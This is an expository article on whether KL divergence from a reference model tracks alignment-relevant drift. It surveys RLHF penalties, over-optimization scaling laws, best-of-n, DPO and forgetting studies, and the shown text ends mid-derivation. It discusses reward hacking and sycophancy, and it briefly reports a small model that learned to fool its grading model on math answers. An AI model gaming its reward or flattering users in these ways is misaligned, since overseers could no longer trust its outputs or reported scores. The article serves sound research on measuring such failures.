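# Is divergence from the reference model a meaningful measure of alignment-relevant drift?

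## What the divergence measures and what is claimed for it

Developers train a large language model in stages, and each stage after the first changes a model that already works. To track the change, they often freeze a copy of the model from an earlier stage, called the reference model, and measure how far the outputs of the model in training have moved from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. It is a single number that can be computed without human judgment, which makes it appealing as a measure of safety. Researchers disagree about whether it is a sound one. A model may move far from its reference simply because it has learned its task, and it may also change for the worse while moving only a little.

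### The training sequence

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, and many later pipelines follow the same outline. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a broad sample of internet text. In supervised fine-tuning, hired labelers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained the model to imitate them. The labelers then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its responses scored higher with the reward model.

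During this last stage, the model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reward model's score is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what people really want, which researchers call the gold reward. If training pushes the proxy reward far enough, the gold reward can start to fall while the proxy reward is still rising. This is called over-optimization. To limit it, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, with the frozen supervised model as the reference. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most implementations still had such a penalty as of 2026. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, though some developers use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

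### A worked example

For two models P and Q that respond to the same prompt, the definition is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words: draw responses from P, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each one, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A value of zero means that the two models behave identically on that prompt, and there is no upper limit.

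Suppose a user shows a model a weak business plan and only two responses are possible, a frank one and a flattering one. The reference model gives the frank response with probability 0.9 and the flattering one with probability 0.1. After training, the policy gives each with probability 0.5. Then

KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

Swapping the two models changes the answer, because the average now runs over the reference model's responses:

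KL(reference ‖ policy) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

The gap can be much wider than this. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy gives one of them a probability of only 0.0001, the policy-first figure is 0.69 nats and the reference-first figure is 3.91. Only the reference-first figure grows without limit as that response gets rarer under the policy.

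The LessWrong post *six and a half intuitions for kl divergence* treats the divergence as the evidence an observer should expect to gather for telling two distributions apart. In the business-plan example, each response from the policy provides 0.51 nats of evidence on average. Ten responses provide an average of 5.1 nats, or odds of roughly 165 to 1 that the policy wrote them rather than the reference.

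Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, explain that the policy-first divergence is sensitive to new behavior, meaning responses the reference would rarely have produced, while the reference-first divergence is sensitive to the loss of old behavior. They prefer the reference-first divergence for studying lost capabilities. For very small parameter changes the two match, since both reduce to the same quadratic function of the change. The policy-first divergence is easier to estimate in reinforcement learning, which already samples from the policy, and it is what practitioners usually mean by "the KL" of a run.

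### The penalized objective and its solution

With the penalty in place, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the coefficient β sets how much reward must be gained to justify a given departure from the reference. This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert gives the derivation. Dividing through by −β turns it into minimizing the average of ln(policy/reference) − reward/β. Up to a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, between the policy and a version of the reference model with every response reweighted by exp(reward/β). A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

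policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(reward(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

for prompt x and response y, where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with equal reward keep the odds the reference gave them, and a response the reference could never produce stays impossible.

Returning to the business plan, suppose the reward model scores the flattering response one point above the frank one. The reference started it at 10%, and the formula gives:

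| β | Probability of the flattering response | KL(policy ‖ reference) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 nats |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.30 nats |

A lower β buys more reward and more divergence. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the rewarded response is a good one.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret KL-penalized training as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. In their view, the penalty makes the training target a whole distribution of responses, whereas reward alone would drive the policy toward the few that score highest.

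In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) intended the penalty to preserve variety, to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores were valid, and, in their story-continuation tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Keeping the scores valid bears directly on reward hacking, but varied, coherent text is weak evidence that a policy is honest.

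Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller change β by up to 2% at each step until the run settled near the target. Their targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. Other researchers set a divergence budget, the largest divergence from the reference that they allow during training.

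### Tokens, responses and prompts

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the divergence of a response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, given the text the policy has written so far. An average of 0.002 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 500 tokens and 10 nats over 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Figures of 0.002 and 10 can therefore describe the same model, and anyone comparing published numbers has to check whether they are per token or per response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training code usually gives the reward once, at the end of the response, but applies the penalty to every token as a difference of log-probabilities.

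These figures are estimates, because no one can sum over every possible response. Practitioners instead sample some responses and average the log-ratios. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) warns that this average is noisy enough to sometimes come out negative, which the true divergence cannot be. The paper proposes computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token of a sampled response, then adding up the results. This estimator is also right on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the plain average.

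The choice of prompts matters at least as much. A reported divergence is an average over a set of prompts, so a model that has moved 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and not at all on the rest has an average of only 0.01 nats. In reinforcement learning, researchers normally measure divergence on the training prompts. To look for side effects, Yuan and colleagues measure it on general prompts, and *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) uses a chosen set outside the target task. *TMS* (2026) proves that the divergence limits how far a model's average test score can change, but the theorem requires the divergence on the test's own prompts, so a low value on coding problems gives no such limit for medical questions.

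The reference model must also stay fixed. Some training recipes periodically replace it with a recent copy of the policy, which resets the divergence to zero no matter how far the policy has already moved from the starting model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, advises keeping the original reference if it is meant to anchor the policy to the starting model's capabilities.

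### Best-of-n sampling

It is possible to optimize a reward without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The winners follow a distribution of their own, so best-of-n has a divergence from the reference too, and the value usually quoted is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking responses by reward. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile u between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives the expression above. The divergence is about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000, so it grows very slowly with n.

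Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the quoted value is an upper bound and that many earlier papers were wrong to treat it as exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound as n increases. The formula is close when every response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, which is more plausible for long free-form text than for yes-or-no answers. The direction of the divergence also matters. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a reference-first bound of n − 1 − ln n, which is 12.2 nats at n = 16.

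### Alignment-relevant drift

Alignment-relevant drift is the part of a model's divergence from the reference model that affects reward hacking, sycophancy, deception or retained capabilities. Most of the change that divergence measures does not matter for safety, such as changes in tone or length and the improvements that training was meant to produce.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward in ways its designers did not want. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests for it with questions such as one in which a student asks for help with a paper on climate change and says he will judge the help by the number of relevant references. The reward-hacking answer is to add plenty of references whether or not they are relevant. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, such as by praising a plan with obvious flaws. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),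 treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking because reward models tend to score agreement highly and training then amplifies it.

Deception, which means leading someone to a false belief when the model has information to the contrary, is the hardest of these to measure. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that testing honesty would mean comparing a model's output with its "belief". They had no way to read that belief, so they tested whether the model's statements were true. Lost capabilities are easier to measure because ordinary benchmarks reveal them. Reinforcement learning made the InstructGPT models worse than GPT-3 at some reading-comprehension tests and at translating French into English, a decline the team called an "alignment tax". They removed much of it by mixing some pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

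### Three claims and three views

People who say KL divergence measures drift may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the divergence tracks drift within a single training run. *What Broke & Why* describes the pattern an engineer would look for. The task reward rises steadily and the run looks like a success, but the divergence from the frozen reference keeps climbing and a held-out test score falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. This claim requires only that divergence and damage rise together within one run.

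A bolder claim is that divergence can be used to compare different runs or methods, so that a model at 10 nats has drifted further, in the sense that matters, than a model at 5. Beirami and colleagues note that researchers customarily compare alignment methods by plotting reward against divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found clean trends within each method they studied, but reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimization. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much the two methods have optimized. The modest claim can survive this, because divergence can still show that a model is drifting further during a run even if it can't show which of two models has drifted more.

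Another claim is that a small divergence guarantees safety. Beirami and colleagues come close to it when they write that a small divergence implies that the reference model's capabilities are largely preserved. A guarantee requires proof that no harmful change is possible within the divergence budget, and even a tight correlation is not proof. Gao and colleagues doubted that such a guarantee exists, because a tiny but well-aimed change could substantially alter a policy's behavior. An accident at OpenAI supports their doubt. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull toward natural language unchanged. The model continued to write fluently, but whatever the prompt, it produced only the sexually explicit text that labelers had been told to rate lowest.

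Three views of the divergence have developed around these claims. The first is that it is a useful gauge, because over-optimization and forgetting both tend to grow with it. The second is that it misses the changes that matter, because a harmful change can be small in nats and a harmless one large. The third is that measuring distance from a trusted model is sound in principle, but KL divergence is the wrong distance to use.

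## The case for divergence as a gauge of over-optimization

The view that divergence is a useful gauge rests largely on one set of experiments. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how hard developers can optimize against an imperfect reward model before the results get worse. The obstacle was the cost of plotting real quality against divergence, which takes fresh human judgments at many points along every run, and enough at each point to detect small differences.

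So they replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This model served as the gold reward, so its scores were correct by definition. They sampled pairs of responses, marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and collected 100,000 such comparisons. They held back 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized GPT-3-style policies against these proxies, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of reinforcement learning runs, so those policies were not penalized for diverging from the starting policy. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

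In the typical run, gold reward climbs, levels off and then falls, while proxy reward keeps rising. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top response out of 100 was a confused answer about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. The top response out of 30,000 was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, slightly better than the sponge. The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts, and on any one prompt more divergence may help or hurt.

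### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Since the divergence is quadratic in small changes, d behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the gold reward R well:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient of the same name. Roughly, α describes how fast reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization then reduces it.

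The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd.

Suppose, for illustration, that β = 0.2 for both methods, with α = 1 for best-of-n and α = 0.6 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, or 54.6 nats.

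| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | | 1.39 |

Best-of-n would lose all its gains by 25 nats of divergence, but nobody is likely to get that far because it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, a limit that doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

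The exponential in the formula for the reinforcement learning peak makes it hard to set a divergence budget in advance. Suppose β is fitted as 0.2 but is really 0.25. The best-of-n peak moves from 6.25 nats to 4, but the reinforcement learning peak moves from 54.6 nats to 16.4, so a budget based on the fitted value would be more than three times too large.

The reinforcement learning formula is also known to be wrong near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes this, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse, and a power law needed a third constant.

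### How well the formulas predict

A curve with two adjustable constants can fit many datasets, so the best evidence for a formula is a prediction made in advance. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it held. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

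The constants also vary smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fit all sizes, while β fell as the proxy got larger. A better reward model therefore moves the peak to a higher divergence. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size.

The size of the policy mattered much less. The team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but the two reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence. If this holds in general, a developer could use a small policy to find the peak with less compute, then use that divergence as the limit for a large policy. Two sizes are weak evidence for that, as the team acknowledged.

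One worry about using divergence as a gauge is that it rises almost steadily throughout a run, so within one run it will correlate with anything else that rises or falls over time, just as a count of training steps would. The same comparison helps with this worry because the larger policy had diverged less than the smaller one after the same number of steps. Since both peaked at nearly the same divergence, they must have peaked at different step counts, so divergence was a better guide to the peak than step count.

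Divergence from the policy that produced the reward model's training data is plausibly a gauge of over-optimization, because it roughly measures how far responses have moved from those the reward model was trained on. Random noise in the proxy reward can't explain why gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold reward, but gold reward never falls. To explain a fall, Gao and colleagues pointed to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout that data, and the reward model would then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

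Mroueh gives this a mathematical form. If the proxy overestimates the gold reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to divergence, the gain in gold reward is at most a term proportional to d minus a term proportional to d². The first d is for the policy trained on the proxy, and the second is for one trained on the gold reward. When the two values of d are similar, the bound has the same shape as the best-of-n formula.

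On this explanation, retraining the reward model on fresh responses should allow a policy to travel further. Gao and colleagues worked out the effect for k rounds of retraining, each covering a distance d/k, assuming that the constants stay the same and that distances add up. The total is

R = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

which puts the peak at k times the previous d, and so at k² times the previous divergence. With two rounds, the 54.6-nat peak in the example above would move to 218 nats. They did not expect this to hold for large k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a simulated gold reward and found that over-optimization did shrink from one round to the next, with the improvement starting to level off after three. A safe divergence for one reward model may therefore be far too strict, or too lax, for the next.

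### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO) or related methods. DPO takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward equals the penalty coefficient times ln(policy/reference). Substituting this into the usual model of human preferences gives a training loss with no reward model in it. The policy never generates responses during training, so it might seem to have nothing to over-optimize.

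Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump anyway. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons, three training methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven penalty coefficients. They replaced gold reward with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose with divergence and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as divergence kept rising. A smaller set of runs with Gemma2-2b, on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, showed a similar trade-off.

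Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the divergence), did about equally well. The improvement therefore comes from using the square root, and the data are not enough to determine which of the two formulas is right.

Divergence was also more informative than the usual training statistics. Rafailov and colleagues checked how accurately each model's implicit reward picked the preferred summary, and how low its training loss was. Among models of the same size, accuracy had no discernible relation to the win rate, and the loss was not much more informative. They illustrate how this can happen with an example of three possible responses, where the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A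 and B minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that puts essentially everything on C, which nobody has rated. If the reference gives C a probability of 1% and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the two policies have the same loss, but the first is 0.01 nats from the reference and the second is 4.6.

Two of their findings give less support to using divergence as a gauge. Under the same penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated at all. In Gao's experiments, policy size made little difference, but reward model size mattered a great deal. The results probably differ because in direct methods the policy is also the reward model.

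The other finding concerns length, which models often exploit because people tend to prefer longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the change in a response's log-probability, relative to the reference, its length alone could explain. Length explained a larger share in runs with smaller divergence budgets. A tight budget limits the total change, but a larger share of that change may come from exploiting length.

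### A ceiling on the gain in reward

These curves are empirical, but theory also ties reward to the square root of divergence. Let K be the divergence of a policy from the reference, and Δ the gain in average gold reward. Suppose that under the reference model the gold reward R is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The proof starts from the fact that no KL divergence is negative, including the one between the policy and a copy of the reference reweighted by exp(t × (R − μ)), for any positive number t. Written out, this is

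0 ≤ K − t × Δ + ln(average of exp(t × (R − μ)) under the reference)

For a normal distribution the last term is t²σ²/2, so

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

Δ ≤ σ × √(2K)

A policy 2 nats from the reference can gain at most 2 standard deviations in reward, and one 8 nats away can gain at most 4, so doubling the possible gain takes four times the divergence. Mroueh proved that the bound applies to every training algorithm, and that rewards need not be exactly normally distributed as long as extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. With heavier tails, the bound is higher.

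A policy usually gains less than the ceiling. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) showed that, for the best policy under a KL penalty, the gain in the reward it is trained on exactly equals the penalty coefficient times the sum of the policy-first and reference-first KL divergences. In the example of the flattering business-plan reviewer, a penalty coefficient of 0.5 let the probability of flattery rise from 10% to 45%, a gain of 0.35 points of reward. That is half the sum of the policy-first divergence, 0.41 nats, and the reference-first divergence, 0.29 nats.

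### A second ceiling set by the preference data

The square-root ceiling keeps rising as K grows, so it can't explain why further optimization stops helping. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found another ceiling, set by the number of comparisons the reward model learned from.

Their model has a large pool of possible responses, each with its own normally distributed gold reward. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, independently of the others. Annotators have compared M pairs of responses, and the policy must choose a relevant response given the results.

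M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. For any response outside that group, the data contain no information, and its expected reward is just the average μ. So no policy, however it is trained, can do better on average than choosing the best relevant response among those that annotators compared. On average there are at most 2pM of these. A calculation like the one above, applied to the highest reward in the group, gives a gain of at most σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both ceilings hold at once:

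Δ ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Extra divergence stops raising the limit when K reaches ln(1 + 2pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, so that every comparison is relevant to every prompt, this threshold is ln(600,001) = 13.3 nats, equivalent to best-of-n with about 1.6 million samples. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, it falls to ln(601) = 6.4 nats, or about 1,600 samples. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the threshold by at most 0.7 nats.

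This is the closest thing in the literature to a rule for choosing a divergence budget, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows p for a real dataset. p represents how well preferences about one prompt carry over to others, and the two values above give budgets that differ by a factor of two. Aouad and colleagues showed that a well-chosen set of comparisons lets a policy come close to the square-root ceiling, but only up to about ln(p√(2M)), which is 6.7 nats for p = 1. The proof does not establish whether extra divergence helps between 6.7 and 13.3 nats. The bound also levels off without declining, so it explains why gold reward stops rising but not why it then falls. The fall needs another cause, such as the errors outside the training data that Gao and colleagues described.

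They tested the theory on a larger version of Gao's setup. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Nemotron family supplied the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, made by sampling 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the Arena chatbot-comparison site and pairing them off. Then they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and optimized against each proxy, both by best-of-n and by reweighting the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, which imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

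For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any level of optimization, and asked how this peak grew with M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy under best-of-n, the fits were:

| Peak gold reward proportional to | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The predicted form, √(ln M), also fitted best for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, with R² between 0.970 and 0.989. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, R² for the smaller proxies fell to around 0.95, and ln M fitted very slightly better for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy.

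These results show clearly that returns to preference data diminish steeply, but they are much weaker evidence for the square root. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons only doubles ln M, and over so short a range ln M and its square root have almost the same shape. Aouad and colleagues also fitted the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurs, which a developer needs to know to set a budget. Their best-of-n runs stopped at about 8 nats, short of the 13.3 that the theory permits at p = 1, and they left human preferences and actual policy training for later work. However, the pattern held even though the gold rewards for individual prompts were visibly skewed and the proof assumes a normal distribution.

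### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Each of the clean curves describes a single optimization method. In Gao's experiments, it took far more divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n to raise the gold reward, and also to lower it, because the two methods search differently. Best-of-n stays close to the reference model. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the last one, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

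The way Gao and colleagues calculated divergence does not explain the gap. They used the standard best-of-n formula, and correcting it as Beirami and colleagues advise could only widen the gap with reinforcement learning.

More recent work supports the same conclusion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the highest reward achievable at each divergence and compared real methods with that limit, on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and on safety training with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n came close to the limit throughout. At any given divergence, PPO and GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, obtained only a fraction of the reward that best-of-n did, even though the team tried many settings and reported the best run.

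Much of the divergence in a reinforcement learning run therefore doesn't increase reward. Some of it may be harmless, such as a shift in phrasing that doesn't affect the reward model's score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. Proxy reward was a better measure than divergence for comparing the methods.

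### Measuring divergence and penalizing it

Even if gold reward falls as divergence grows, penalizing divergence may not help more than stopping the run early. In the one group of runs where Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, a stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings. Lambert gives a different account, in which a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence but requires more training steps.

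Gao's result is evidence against using the penalty to prevent over-optimization, but it supports using divergence to measure it. Runs with different penalties took different paths at different speeds, yet the divergence each had reached was still enough to predict its gold reward. Engineers use divergence in roughly this way. Lambert reports that researchers follow it closely during training and compare it across runs, partly because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model.

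Some developers have since dropped the KL penalty where they can check answers by rule, as in mathematics. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, note that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. They instead penalize the size of the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to update the model. This is meant to steer the policy away from narrow spikes in the proxy reward, which are more likely to be errors. It outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments. In one run, a small model learned to fool the larger model that was grading its math answers, and the true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew. Gradient size can therefore also serve as a warning sign, at least for this kind of failure.

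### From overall quality to particular behaviors

This evidence best supports the most modest of the three claims, that divergence tracks deterioration within a single training run. The support is good because the hump appears with best-of-n, reinforcement learning and direct preference methods, and one formula predicted results before they were measured.

The stronger claim, that divergence can rank different runs, holds only under narrow conditions. Gao's runs were comparable when they shared a reward model and an optimization method, even if they differed in policy size or penalty strength. Changing the method or retraining the reward model invalidates the comparison.

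Mroueh's version of the square-root bound guarantees a limit on losses as well as gains, but at 6 nats it allows the average gold reward to fall by almost 3.5 standard deviations. The bound also limits only the average, and only under an assumption about tails, so small targeted changes or heavy-tailed errors could do a good deal of harm despite it.

Even the modest claim is about a single overall score. Gao and colleagues used a reward model's rating as the gold reward, Aouad and colleagues used a larger reward model's, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's preferences between summaries. None of them counted lies, flattery or faked test results. Gold reward can fall because answers ramble, without any dishonesty, and it can rise while a policy becomes more sycophantic if the gold model has learned from people who like being agreed with. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup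 leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what those people want. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

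## The case for divergence as a predictor of lost capabilities

Ordinary benchmarks can reveal lost capabilities only if the developer knows which ones to run. A general-purpose model has more skills than anyone can test, and a developer who trains it on algebra may not think to check its French. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that the KL divergence from the reference model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, regardless of the training method. They use the reference-first direction, and their reference is the model before it learned the task. The measurement needs no data from old tasks, so a developer could track it during training.

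Other researchers have adopted the idea. *GFT* (2026), which proposes a new training method, uses the average divergence on the training data as a proxy for forgetting.

### Language models and a robot

Shenfeld and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on math problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by imitating correct answers, which for math and chemistry came from stronger models. Others learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. The team measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding. They also trained OpenVLA,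 a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

Longer or more aggressive training usually brings both more learning and more forgetting, so a fair comparison has to hold new-task accuracy fixed. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As new-task accuracy rose, scores on old tasks barely moved with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The decline was steepest in math, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops on old ones. Larger models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off on chemistry.

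When the team plotted forgetting in the language models against KL divergence, a quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation (R² = 0.71). They attribute the rest to noise in their estimates, noting that the errors of the fit average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so forgetting could also depend on something that KL divergence doesn't measure.

### The small image test

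Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. They trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and tested how well it still recognized clothing. The network only had to get each digit's parity right. Any even label was correct for an even digit, so many different policies could score 100%.

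This freedom makes it possible to compare policies that are equally accurate but at different distances from the reference. Suppose that, for a picture of a 6, the starting network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. Three ways to label the picture are:

| Training labels for even digits | KL(policy ‖ reference) once learned |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.71 nats |
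| 0 or 4, equally often | 1.02 nats |
| Each even label equally often | 0.11 nats |

The team used the first two schemes as examples of arbitrary supervision. The third illustrates the labels they constructed by removing the wrong answers for each image and keeping the network's own relative probabilities for the correct ones. A policy that matches these labels has the smallest divergence of any policy with perfect accuracy. Networks trained on these labels forgot less than networks trained by reinforcement learning and had the best trade-off of any method in the test.

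This is the paper's best evidence, because the team deliberately changed the divergence while keeping the supervised training method. In a related check, they trained a network by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, and it matched its teacher on both tasks. The policy a model ends up with therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm that produced it.

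Across all methods in the small test, a quadratic in the reference-first divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. No other measure did as well:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, reference-first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, policy-first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
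| Change in internal activations (L2 distance) | 0.55 |
| Change in weights, unweighted (L1 distance) | 0.34 |

A fit this close is easier to get in the small test than in a language model. The network uses the same ten outputs for digits and clothing, so training that pushes digits toward outputs 0 and 1 can easily push clothing there too. The roughly 500 runs per method also include checkpoints from partway through training, and divergence and forgetting both tend to grow during training. That can't fully explain the fit, though, because the two arbitrary labelings produced different trade-offs between learning and forgetting but the same curve of forgetting against divergence.

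### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Reinforcement learning trains a model on responses that it has just written, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually trains it on someone else's. Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference with a short piece of algebra. Let s be the reference model's success rate on a prompt, and let C be the distribution that remains after discarding its wrong responses. For any policy q that gives only correct responses,

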